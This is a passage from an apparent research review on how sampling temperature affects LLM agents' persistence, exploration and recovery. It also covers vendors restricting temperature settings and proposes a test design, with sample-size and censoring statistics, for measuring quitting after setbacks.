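Two other experiments found the highest success at an intermediate temperature. In *SOLVENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan how to make a molecule by working backwards to chemicals a laboratory can buy. The agent proposes a route, checks whether the starting chemicals are in stock, and revises the route if any are missing. The researchers tested each temperature once on the same 500 molecules, without truncation.

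| | T = 0.6 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.9 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65.8% | 66.8% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Stock checks per run | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.43 |

The agent's success rate was 5.0 percentage points higher at temperature 0.8 than at 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 9.8. The intervals for the other comparisons with 0.8 all include zero. The results are therefore also consistent with a success rate that is flat from 0.6 to 0.9 and drops slightly at 1.0. The 5-point gap may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose 0.8 for having the highest success rate of the five temperatures.

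*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer peak at a much higher temperature. The agent directs a simulated robot arm fitting objects into the compartments of a cupboard. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, and a second copy of the model scores each from 0 to 100. The arm carries out the highest-scoring action. The agent also retrains both copies during the task, using its own assessments of what went wrong.

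| Temperature | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects placed in a compartment | 52.6% | 60.0% | 59.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% |

The sharp fall above a temperature of 1.5 resembles the collapse of coding agents at similar temperatures. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to incoherent or physically impossible actions, which leave the scoring model without a good option to choose.

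### Why choosing among candidates raises the best temperature

An agent that chooses among several sampled actions can tolerate more randomness than one that runs the first action it writes, because it needs only one good sample, whereas the other agent runs every bad action it samples.

Suppose an agent chooses between one right action and one wrong action at each decision, and each action is one token. At T = 1, the right action has a probability of 0.9 at 60% of decisions and 0.1 at the other 40%. The table shows how often the agent acts correctly with one sample, and with six samples and a selector that always recognises the right action.

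| Temperature | One sample | Best of six samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | 58% | 79% |
| 2 | 55% | 93% |

Greedy decoding is best with one sample but worst with six, because all six samples are identical and the selector has nothing to choose between. A real model would not keep improving as the temperature rose, because at a high enough temperature almost every sample would be unusable.

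The cupboard experiment fits this account. With one greedy candidate, the agent placed 53.0% of the objects, about the same as at T = 0. With six candidates it placed 60.0%, and with ten it placed 58.8%. Hong and colleagues did not test the agent with only one candidate at T = 1.25, so it is unknown whether the randomness would have helped without a selector.

The selector also has to be good. When the agent did not retrain itself after its actions, adding the selector raised the share of objects placed by only 0.7 percentage points, from 44.5% to 45.2%. With retraining, the selector raised it by 6.7 points, from 53.5% to 60.2%. Hong and colleagues explain that without retraining, the scores were overconfident and often wrong.

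The best temperature for this agent is therefore a poor guide for most coding and terminal agents, which run the first command they write. Wang and colleagues' agent, which had no selector, did best at 0.8, as this explanation would predict. However, the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### New actions and new approaches

An agent can vary its actions without changing its approach. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent playing a puzzle game whose rules it had to discover. Its hypothesis was that it had to dock certain coloured shapes together. At step 928 it noted that it had docked them and received no reward, so the hypothesis was wrong. By step 972 it had docked them again on a fresh board. Measured by the number of distinct actions, this would count as exploration, although the agent was still testing a hypothesis it had already rejected.

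In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a measure based on where an agent goes rather than how it words its actions. The agent moves through a grid and can see only the squares near it. Some squares hold tasks, which it must complete in the right order to reach a goal. If no known task is ready, the agent has to explore, and a move that brings it no closer to any unvisited square is an exploration error. If the goal is ready and the agent knows where it is, a move that brings the agent no closer to the goal is an exploitation error. When both exploring and doing a known task would be reasonable, a wasted move counts as both kinds of error.

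An agent could still wander between two equally distant targets while always getting closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also calculate a staleness score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e is the number of crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n is the number of visits to the same square beyond the second. If an agent walks back and forth between two squares and crosses the connection four times, c is 0, e is 2 and n is 1, so S is 3. When several targets are available, a move that increases S counts as an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

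Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Exploration errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors accounted for 0.6%. The relation with exploration errors is partly built into the task, since an agent cannot complete tasks it has not found. It may also reflect differences in general capability between the models.

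All 13 models ran at temperature 0, so this result does not show that higher temperatures help. Exploring well in this task means searching systematically. An agent that moved at random would keep returning to squares it already knew and make many exploration errors.

The researchers reduced these errors without adding randomness. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, while one favouring exploitation lowered it to 50%. When the scaffold gave the agent an organised record of the map and its tasks, success rose from 63.0% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 51.9% to 88.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An agent that uses greedy decoding can therefore find new options if it has a record of which ones it has already tried.

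How well agents explore also limits their success in search tasks. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents have to find the item that a conversation refers to. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the right item never appeared in the agent's results. When it did appear, these models chose it 87% to 91% of the time. Several other agents found little more after their first few tool calls.

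Training also affects how widely an agent explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of three text-based environments agents discovered when they had no task to complete. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks lowered the average for Qwen3-4B from 28.5% to 18.8%. However, the paper also reports that ineffective exploration can make later performance worse, so exploring more is not always better.

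In Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory, the list of untried candidates that reduced re-testing also led two models to make much better final choices on real protein data. But another model re-tested too little and relied on single noisy readings, and on the generated data it made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy.

### Variety within a run and across runs

Recovery depends on variety within a run, because the agent has to change its approach after a failure. Separate attempts at the same task benefit from variety across runs. An agent can have a lot of one kind of variety and almost none of the other.

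In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work in each of 50 rounds to one of two peers, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, most agents chose the better peer either almost every time or almost never. They settled on a peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar pattern when models searched for the highest point of a hidden function. The models often committed early to a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget near it.

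Pooling the runs would hide agents' tendency to keep choosing the same peer within a run. If half of the runs always chose one peer and half always chose the other, the pooled choices would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though the entropy within each run would be 0. A higher temperature could make an agent's early choice more random without helping it switch away from a bad one.

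Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied how much agents' actions vary across runs of the same question. Four models each tried 200 questions ten times at T = 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the models used tools to search, read and submit an answer. Ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

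Models succeeded less often when their behaviour was more varied. When a model used at most two sequences on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, since hard ones lead to both wrong answers and longer, more varied searches. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relation disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and became weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but remained fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro.

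A smaller test with 20 questions and five runs per setting varied the temperature directly.

| Model | Different sequences, T = 0 | T = 0.7 | Accuracy, T = 0 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |

All four models behaved more variably at the higher temperature, but none became clearly more accurate. GPT-5 gained two points, which is two runs out of 100. GPT-4o, an older model, was 9 points more accurate at T = 0 than at the higher temperature.

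Mehta also found that a temperature setting may have no effect. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at T = 0.7, because the service applied the temperature only when top-p was below 1. Setting top-p to 0.95 fixed this. An evaluator who had not compared the runs would have reported that sampling at 0.7 produces nearly deterministic behaviour.

A consistent agent can also make the same mistake every time. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions had at most two different action sequences and a wrong majority answer. On the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong by Mehta's automatic scoring. However, about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "and" instead of "&". Of the 69 cases with at least four different sequences, 27 included at least one correct run.

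These 27 cases show that varied attempts sometimes find an answer to a hard question. They are not directly comparable with the consistent cases, because Mehta scored those by the majority answer. An evaluator also needs a way to recognise the correct run. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because the agents tended to repeat their errors.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) examines in much more detail how temperature affects success over repeated attempts. The researchers gave four models questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

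Almost every question had a single best temperature. For some questions, greedy decoding always gave the right answer, and the success rate fell as the temperature rose. For others, greedy decoding always failed, and the success rate rose with temperature to a peak and then fell. For many of the easier questions in this second group, the peak was just above 0, so a little randomness was enough to avoid the wrong greedy answer. Results at temperature 0 understate what a model can do on such questions.

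Different questions have different best temperatures, so spreading attempts over several temperatures can solve more questions than using one. Compared with any single temperature kept the same throughout, the best possible mixture solved about 10% more questions for at least some numbers of attempts. But most of this advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

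They explain this with two questions that have different best temperatures. An evaluator can make half of the K attempts at each question's best temperature, where success has probability P_E, or make all of them at a compromise temperature, where it has probability P_C for both questions. If a question is almost never solved at the other's best temperature and both probabilities are small, splitting the attempts is better only when

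P_E > 2 × P_C

With 100 attempts and P_E = 0.02, splitting solves each question 64% of the time. A compromise temperature with P_C = 0.015 solves it 78% of the time, because all 100 attempts have a reasonable chance of success. If P_C were 0.008, the compromise would solve it 55% of the time, and splitting would be better.

The models in this study wrote single answers and started each attempt from scratch, so the results apply to restarting an agent but not to how it recovers within a run.

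### Final success and recovery

A final success rate combines runs that went well from the start with runs that recovered. If a is the share of runs that reach the goal without a setback and r is the share of the remaining runs that recover, then

success = a + (1 − a) × r

Suppose that raising the temperature lowers a from 0.5 to 0.3 because the agent makes more mistakes, but raises r from 0.20 to 0.35 because it responds to them better. Success falls from 60% to 54.5% even though recovery improves. A similar improvement in recovery could have gone undetected in Mehta's test, where accuracy stayed flat, and in Model E's scores, which declined. Hong and colleagues' cupboard task involves many failed placements, but their temperature results also count only the objects placed by the end. Park and colleagues measured final success and wasted moves.

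Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery, with a test that limited the number of turns. With two turns, the agent could check one route before giving its answer, and it succeeded on 27.2% of molecules. With five turns it succeeded on 68.0%, which is equivalent to solving 56% of the molecules it had missed with two. Most of that gain probably came from revising routes after a check had found a chemical missing. They ran this test only at T = 0.8, so it does not show whether temperature affects recovery.

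They also tested how much the agent depended on accurate information about its failures, using 500 more molecules and a single temperature. In one condition, the stock check gave the right number of missing chemicals but named the wrong ones. In another, it gave no information about availability.

| Stock information | Success | Stock checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 68.2% | 2.40 |
| Assigned to the wrong chemicals | 39.0% | 3.27 |
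| Withheld | 17.6% | 3.63 |

When the information was wrong or missing, the agent made more checks, so it would look more persistent by that count, but its success rate fell by 29 to 51 percentage points. Success rates at the best and worst temperatures differed by only 5 points.

Hong and colleagues found that extra steps do not replace this kind of learning. An agent without the selector or retraining solved 8.8% of a separate set of household tasks. With three times as many steps, it solved 8.5% and kept repeating failed placements.

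## Which temperature is the right reference, and what test would decide?

Whether a run at temperature 0 understates or overstates an agent's persistence depends on the temperature it is compared with. That reference could be the temperature at which people will use the agent, the one at which its developers trained it, or the one at which it solves the most tasks. The same run can overstate persistence relative to one of these and understate it relative to another.

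Suppose developers train an agent at temperature 1, a company uses it at 0.6, and it solves the most tasks at 0.3. An evaluator tests it at temperature 0 and records what it does after its first setback.

| Temperature | Keeps working after the setback | Reaches the goal | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | Evaluator's test |
| 0.3 | 80% | 35% | Best success |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% | Deployment |
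| 1 | 55% | 25% | Training |

The test understates persistence by 10 percentage points if the reference is the temperature with the best success, and overstates it by 15 if the reference is the training temperature. If the reference is the deployment temperature, the test matches persistence exactly but still understates success. Persistence can rise and then fall like this as temperature increases if the agent faces two kinds of setback. At some, quitting is the most likely single choice, and a little randomness lets the agent continue. At others, quitting is unlikely, and a lot of randomness makes the agent quit.

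### What each reference measures

The deployment temperature is the right reference for predicting what an agent will do for its users. An evaluator who wants to know how often a coding assistant will give up on a bug should test it with the product's temperature and truncation rule. An open model has no single deployment temperature, because anyone who downloads it can choose one, so the evaluator has to test several common settings and report the results for each.

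The training temperature matters because reinforcement learning rewards runs sampled at that temperature, so the quitting rate at that temperature is the one that training directly shaped. But the training temperature is often hard to find out, and it is unconfirmed even for DeepSWE-preview, whose developers published much of their method. A model may also be trained in several stages at different temperatures.

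The temperature with the best task success shows what a well-tuned agent can do. It is a poor standard for persistence because a success rate doesn't measure effort wasted on impossible tasks. The best temperature also varies with the tasks, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain from tuning.

The choice of reference temperature hardly matters for DeepSWE-preview, because T = 1 is its recommended temperature, probably its training temperature, and the better of the two tested. Its low score at temperature 0 therefore understates its success whichever of the three is the reference. For other agents, a claim that low temperature understates or overstates persistence is incomplete without a reference temperature. The deployment temperature is the best default, since most people who ask about an agent's persistence want to know how it will behave in use.

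### What developers allow

Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for many recent closed models. Google's rules changed within a year. In the November 2025 *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommended keeping the default temperature of 1.0. It warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks, and said that Gemini 3's reasoning was "optimized for the default setting". This wording suggests that Google trained the model at or near T = 1, but Google does not state this.

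In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash and all later models. Google Cloud now advises developers to remove these settings from requests to every Gemini 3 model, because the model "manages its own sampling". According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, the service ignores the settings. An evaluator could therefore request temperature 0 from Gemini 4 Argon, receive no error, and publish results from the default setting as if they came from greedy decoding.

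Molinaro and colleagues compared two temperatures with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Karim and Keon did the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these experiments can no longer be repeated through the same service. Since December 1, 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of Google's announcements. Neither replacement lets users set the temperature.

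Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules into the system instruction. Such rules can't replace greedy decoding in a persistence test because they change the prompt, which affected re-testing more than temperature did in Karim and Keon's laboratory task. Google also recommends a medium or high reasoning level for agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so that they don't stop using tools too early. With these models, an evaluator can study how the amount of reasoning affects persistence, but not how temperature does.

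Anthropic has made a similar change. Its 2025 guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that these settings are ignored. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, summarises Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.7 and reports that any non-default value for these settings now produces an error. If so, a request for temperature 0 fails visibly when sent directly to Anthropic but appears to work when sent through OpenRouter.

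The evidence on OpenAI's models comes from researchers who used them. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that writes its own tools as it works, and found that GPT-5 and its smaller versions did not support temperature 0. Molinaro and colleagues likewise report that GPT-5's temperature was fixed at 1. These reports cast doubt on Mehta's comparison of GPT-5 at temperatures 0 and 0.7, because if the service ignored the setting, both results came from temperature 1.

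Developers of open models can only recommend a temperature, since users run the models themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as examples. Testing such a model at temperature 0 goes against its developers' advice. The result may still be useful, but it doesn't predict how an agent will behave when its users follow that advice.

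### What evaluators choose

Evaluators who can choose a temperature do not agree on one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, tested whether restarting from the middle of earlier attempts makes repeated attempts more efficient. Their temperature settings differ from those of Xia and colleagues, although both groups built on the mini-swe-agent scaffold and used SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Xia and colleagues | Ding and Zhang |
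|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-5 models | 1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 0.8 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | not tested | 0.2 |

Xia and colleagues kept the scaffold's usual temperature for Claude, used T = 1 for the OpenAI models because T = 0 was unavailable, and followed Google's advice for Gemini 3 Pro. Ding and Zhang chose the temperatures that, in their experience, gave the best performance, so task success determined their reference.

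Both groups ran Gemini 3 Pro, but their scores do not show whether Google's warning about low temperatures applies to coding. Xia and colleagues' agent solved 77.4% of issues with a single attempt at T = 1. Ding and Zhang ran the same agent at T = 0.2 and solved 75.6%, even though they made ten separate attempts per issue and selected one of the resulting fixes. Ten attempts should have helped, so the lower temperature may have hurt. But the gap is only nine issues out of 500, and with the basic mini-swe-agent, Ding and Zhang scored higher than Xia and colleagues, 75.4% to 74.2%. Ding and Zhang also removed the limit on cost, which further complicates the comparison.

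These settings make comparisons of persistence between models unreliable. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up less often than GPT-5 in Xia and colleagues' experiment, the reason could be the model or the temperature, because one model ran at temperature 0 and the other at 1. In the simplified model of quitting, temperature alone could make two copies of the same language model look like very different agents.

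Someone who looks only at the settings can also mistake a model's weakness for an effect of temperature. Xia and colleagues found that asking agents to write their own tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on 50 issues from 62% to 76%, but lowered the success of GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, from 44% to 14%. GPT-5-Nano did not understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. The larger GPT-5 improved at the same temperature, T = 1, which suggests that temperature alone did not cause the drop.

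Running every model at T = 1 would remove only part of the problem, because the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. Temperature divides a model's scores, and those scores have no common scale across models. If one model's scores were twice as large as another's, it would need T = 2 to produce the probabilities that the other produces at T = 1. It is safer to measure how each model changes between its own low and high temperatures, and then compare the changes.

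### A test that starts at the setback

Even within one model, comparing complete runs mixes two effects, because temperature changes both which setbacks an agent meets and how it responds to them. An agent that makes fewer mistakes at T = 0.2 may quit less often only because it meets fewer setbacks. An evaluator can separate the two effects by starting every run from the same setback.

1. Let the agent work until its first setback, then save its context, its files and the state of any running programs.
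2. Restore this state many times and continue from it at each temperature, for example 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the same prompt, tools, budget and truncation rule.
3. Give the agent an explicit command for stopping, so that the log distinguishes quitting from a broken response.
4. Record whether each run quits, repeats the failed action, tries a new approach or reaches the goal. The person or model that classifies the actions should not know the temperature.
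5. Do the same for many other setbacks, on tasks that the agent can solve and on tasks that nobody could.

The evaluator should collect setbacks at more than one temperature. A setback from a run at T = 1 may follow text that the agent would almost never write under greedy decoding, in which case the agent's response at T = 0 would be weak evidence about ordinary greedy runs. Saving the state at each setback and continuing from it at every temperature shows whether persistence depends on the temperature before the setback or the temperature after it.

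A fixed truncation rule such as top-p can still allow quitting at one temperature and exclude it at another. Choosing the candidate tokens before applying the temperature avoids this. Repeating the test with a second rule would show whether the rule or the temperature has more influence.

The test includes unsolvable tasks because stopping is sometimes the right decision. One way to create them is to borrow the temporary and lasting faults from *Knowing When to Stop* and pair them so that they look alike at the first setback. The temporary fault leaves the task solvable, while a lasting fault with no workaround makes it unsolvable. These invented results show why both versions matter.

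| Temperature | Quits, solvable version | Quits, unsolvable version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 60% |

At T = 1, the agent gives up only slightly more often than at T = 0 when the task is solvable, and it is much better at recognising when the task is unsolvable, so most of the extra persistence at T = 0 is wasted. A test with only the unsolvable version would miss this and make the agent seem far less persistent at T = 1.

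Each of the positions predicts a different result.

| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Low temperature understates persistence | More quitting at low temperature |
| Low temperature understates effective goal pursuit | Fewer new approaches and recoveries at low temperature, whatever happens to quitting |
| Low temperature overstates persistence | Less quitting and more repetition at low temperature |
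| Temperature matters little | Only small differences on every measure |
| The truncation rule matters more | Larger differences between rules than between temperatures |

Several of these could be true of one agent, which might both quit and recover less often at low temperature.

Ding and Zhang have already built much of the software this test would need. It records the changes an agent makes to the code and restores an earlier state by reapplying them. If the agent has altered anything else, for example by installing a package, the software reruns all the earlier commands. The agent then writes a new step in place of the old one and continues. In one case, the issue named message.py as the likely source of a bug. Agents starting from scratch focused on that file and failed, but an agent restarted from an earlier state looked in utils.py and fixed the bug.

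However, their experiment had a different purpose and does not answer the question about persistence. They used one temperature per model. They chose restart points where the agent had explored unusual files or reasoned at length, without looking for setbacks. They also discarded earlier runs whose final changes broke existing tests, which removed many of the failures that a test of persistence would need.

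Two other experiments cover other parts of the test. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the start of a loop at two temperatures, but they used mathematical text and no tools. Chen and colleagues sampled agents' next actions from 300 saved points, but did not continue the runs.

The test requires control of the sampler, so outside researchers would have to run it on open models. Only the developer could run it on closed models that ignore the temperature setting. Outsiders can still measure how often such a model quits under its default sampling, which is also the setting used in deployment.

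### Runs that the budget cuts off

Some runs will use up their budget before the agent quits or reaches the goal. Statisticians call these runs censored. We know that the agent had not quit when the budget ran out, but not what it would have done next.

Suppose 100 runs start from a setback in an unsolvable task. Ten quit at once. The budget then cuts off 30 of the others before they meet a second setback. The remaining 60 meet one, and 12 of them quit. Counting the censored runs as persistent gives a quitting rate of 22%, and leaving them out gives 22 of 70, or 31%. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, calculates the chance of continuing at each setback from the runs that were still being observed:

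(90 / 100) × (48 / 60) = 0.72

The estimated chance of quitting by the second setback is therefore 28%.

This estimate assumes that the censored runs would have gone on to behave like the others. Loops can break that assumption. The true rate would be 22% if all 30 censored runs were stuck in endless loops, and 52% if all 30 were about to quit. Since loops are often more common at low temperatures, the error could differ between the temperatures the evaluator is comparing. A report should therefore give the number of censored runs at each temperature and say how many were looping.

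On solvable tasks, success has to count as a separate outcome rather than as censoring, because an agent that has reached its goal can no longer quit.

The kind of budget also affects which runs get cut off. Xia and colleagues stopped each run after 250 steps or $3. Their agent spent an average of $0.68 per issue with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.05 with GPT-5-Mini, so the cost limit was about four times the average for the first model and 60 times for the second. An expensive model would reach that limit much sooner on a long, difficult task. A limit in tokens or dollars can also cut off more runs at a temperature that makes the agent write longer responses. A generous step limit is fairer for testing persistence, with a separate limit on the length of each response to stop endless text.

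### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the true quitting rate is 40% at one temperature and 50% at another. The number of independent runs needed at each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, n is about 390. Telling 45% from 50% would take about 1,560 runs per temperature, so showing that temperature matters little needs a much larger experiment than finding a big effect.

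Runs that continue from the same setback are not independent, since some setbacks make almost every run quit and others almost none. If an evaluator makes m runs from each saved state, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar runs from the same state are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs from different states, and 1 if they always end in the same way. The table assumes that ρ is 0.3.

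| Runs per saved state | Total runs per temperature | Saved states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 860 | 172 |
| 10 | 1,440 | 144 |
| 50 | 6,120 | 122 |

Making 50 runs per state instead of ten quadruples the total work but reduces the number of states needed by only about 22. Collecting more setbacks is therefore better than running many continuations from a few. This is especially true at temperature 0, where runs from the same state are often nearly identical and ρ may be close to 1.

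These totals are conservative because they treat the two temperatures as separate experiments. If both use the same saved states, the evaluator can compare them state by state, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard setbacks. Even the full totals are affordable, since ten runs from each of 144 states at two temperatures would cost about $2,000 at $0.68 per run. Bjarnason and colleagues have already run a much larger experiment.
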